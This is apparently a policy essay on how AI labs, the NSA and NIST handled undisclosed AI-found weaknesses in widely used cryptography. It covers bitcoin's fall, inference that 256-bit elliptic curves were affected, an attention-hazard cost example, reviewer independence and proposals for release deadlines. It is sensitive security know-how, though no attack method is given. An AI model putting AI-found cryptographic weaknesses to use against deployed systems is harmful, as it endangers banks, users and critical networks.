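The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own communications, had already warned people with two other offices on 2 December, three days before the joint statement. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the owners of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, and eight large technology companies supported it. The next day NIST (2026), the agency that sets American civilian standards, promised in a brief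 statement a faster timetable for retiring older methods. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real.

In response, bitcoin, which uses elliptic-curve signatures to protect its owners' money, fell to a two-year low (Constantin, 2026, in *Prince*), while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, Johnson (2026) blames the lack of detail for increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. By 5 December, an American official was assuring Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that "people don't need to hoard food" (2026, in *The world is not ending*). Secrecy probably made the alarm worse, but bitcoin might have fallen just as far if the companies had named elliptic curves and said how weak they were.

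The NSA's guidance may have given away the target in less than a day. It told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). From that list, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred within hours that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's 2025 guidance already favoured the same alternatives. If Valsorda was wrong, some defenders may have spent the week worrying about the wrong systems.

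Even without such clues, the announcement creates the attention hazard that Bostrom described. Suppose that a rival laboratory must spend $1 million to examine one encryption method thoroughly, and thinks each method has a 10% chance of containing a weakness it can find. It therefore expects to spend $10 million for each weakness it finds. Then it learns that someone has found a weakness in one of five methods. If its model is as capable as the finder's, it will need three searches on average, at a cost of $3 million. If the announcement had named the method, the cost would have been $1 million. The announcement thus saves the rival $7 million without the name, compared with $9 million with it. Once researchers have decided to issue a warning, withholding the method's name gives less protection than it seems to.

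Withholding the name harms defenders more if they can't replace everything at once. Hurst argues that people don't need to know whether Valsorda is right, because they should move to post-quantum encryption either way. That is true of the final goal, but an organisation with thousands of old devices has to choose which to replace first. Valsorda thought that RSA and a longer elliptic curve might be safe for now, and knowing this for certain would be very useful in making that choice. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and cause outages.

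Google DeepMind's disclosure in November avoided this problem. Its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found ways to forge signatures and recover keys for 1024-bit RSA with fewer resources (Kovacs 2026, *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Users learned that they should replace 1024-bit keys and that 2048-bit keys were not affected. DeepMind could be this specific because few important systems should still depend on such old keys, and longer ones were already in wide use. The December weaknesses concerned cryptography in current use, so naming it would have carried more risk. But the RSA case shows that a discoverer can name the target and the remedy in a warning, and decide separately whether to publish the method.

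### Who chooses the reviewers?

Outside reviewers can check a result that stays secret. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and reported that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, according to Happe and colleagues. That is better evidence than Anthropic's word, since the institute doesn't sell the model. The six firms that review the software flaws Anthropic finds are less independent because Anthropic engaged them, but the software's maintainers also see the reports and can complain about bad ones.

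Reviewers of the December findings were in a weaker position. Soghoian, an independent security expert, understands that the people who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and risk losing access to further information if they speak. If they think the government is understating the danger or has chosen the wrong remedy, they can't tell the public.

The government may also tighten control over who sees such work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography research in the AI industry and wants to see important findings first. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused this research at the agency's request, and one feared that foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

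The main objection is that the NSA has a conflict of interest. A weakness that threatens American banks may also let the agency read foreign messages, so it can gain by keeping the weakness secret longer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, nevertheless thinks the government is right to decide who sees such discoveries, because they matter so much to national security. Soghoian, like Goldwasser, doubts that anyone can contain mathematical discoveries, and he expects foreign companies to do the research anyway. The same Reuters story mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, secrecy would give most organisations much less time than they need to replace their encryption.

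Anthropic and OpenAI also say they are strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help customers develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This takes a useful tool away from criminals, but also from university cryptographers, whose job is to attack these systems before anyone else does. The companies defend their own research on the same ground, saying that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

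Earlier controls on security research also affected people they weren't meant for. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, extended their controls to software for breaking into computers. According to Happe and colleagues, the controls hindered routine work such as reporting flaws across borders and running international bug-bounty programmes. After protests from researchers and companies, the United States declined to apply the rules as written, and the countries narrowed them.

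A fixed date for release would limit the power of whoever holds a secret. Anthropic's deadlines for software flaws let outsiders see when the company is late, but the December statement set no date for publishing anything. Another option is to give the secret to a separate organisation, as Microsoft's team did with its protein data. Soghoian wants the government to brief outside cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and wants NIST rather than the NSA to explain the findings. Every additional person makes a leak more likely, but reviewers from several countries and institutions would make it harder for any one country or institution to keep a weakness for its own use.

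Reviewers have to run a pipeline to check it, not just read a report. The owner can host the pipeline and record each run, which keeps the code private but lets the owner see which programs the reviewers search and what they find. If the reviewers get their own copy, they can work unobserved, but the owner can't be sure of getting it back.
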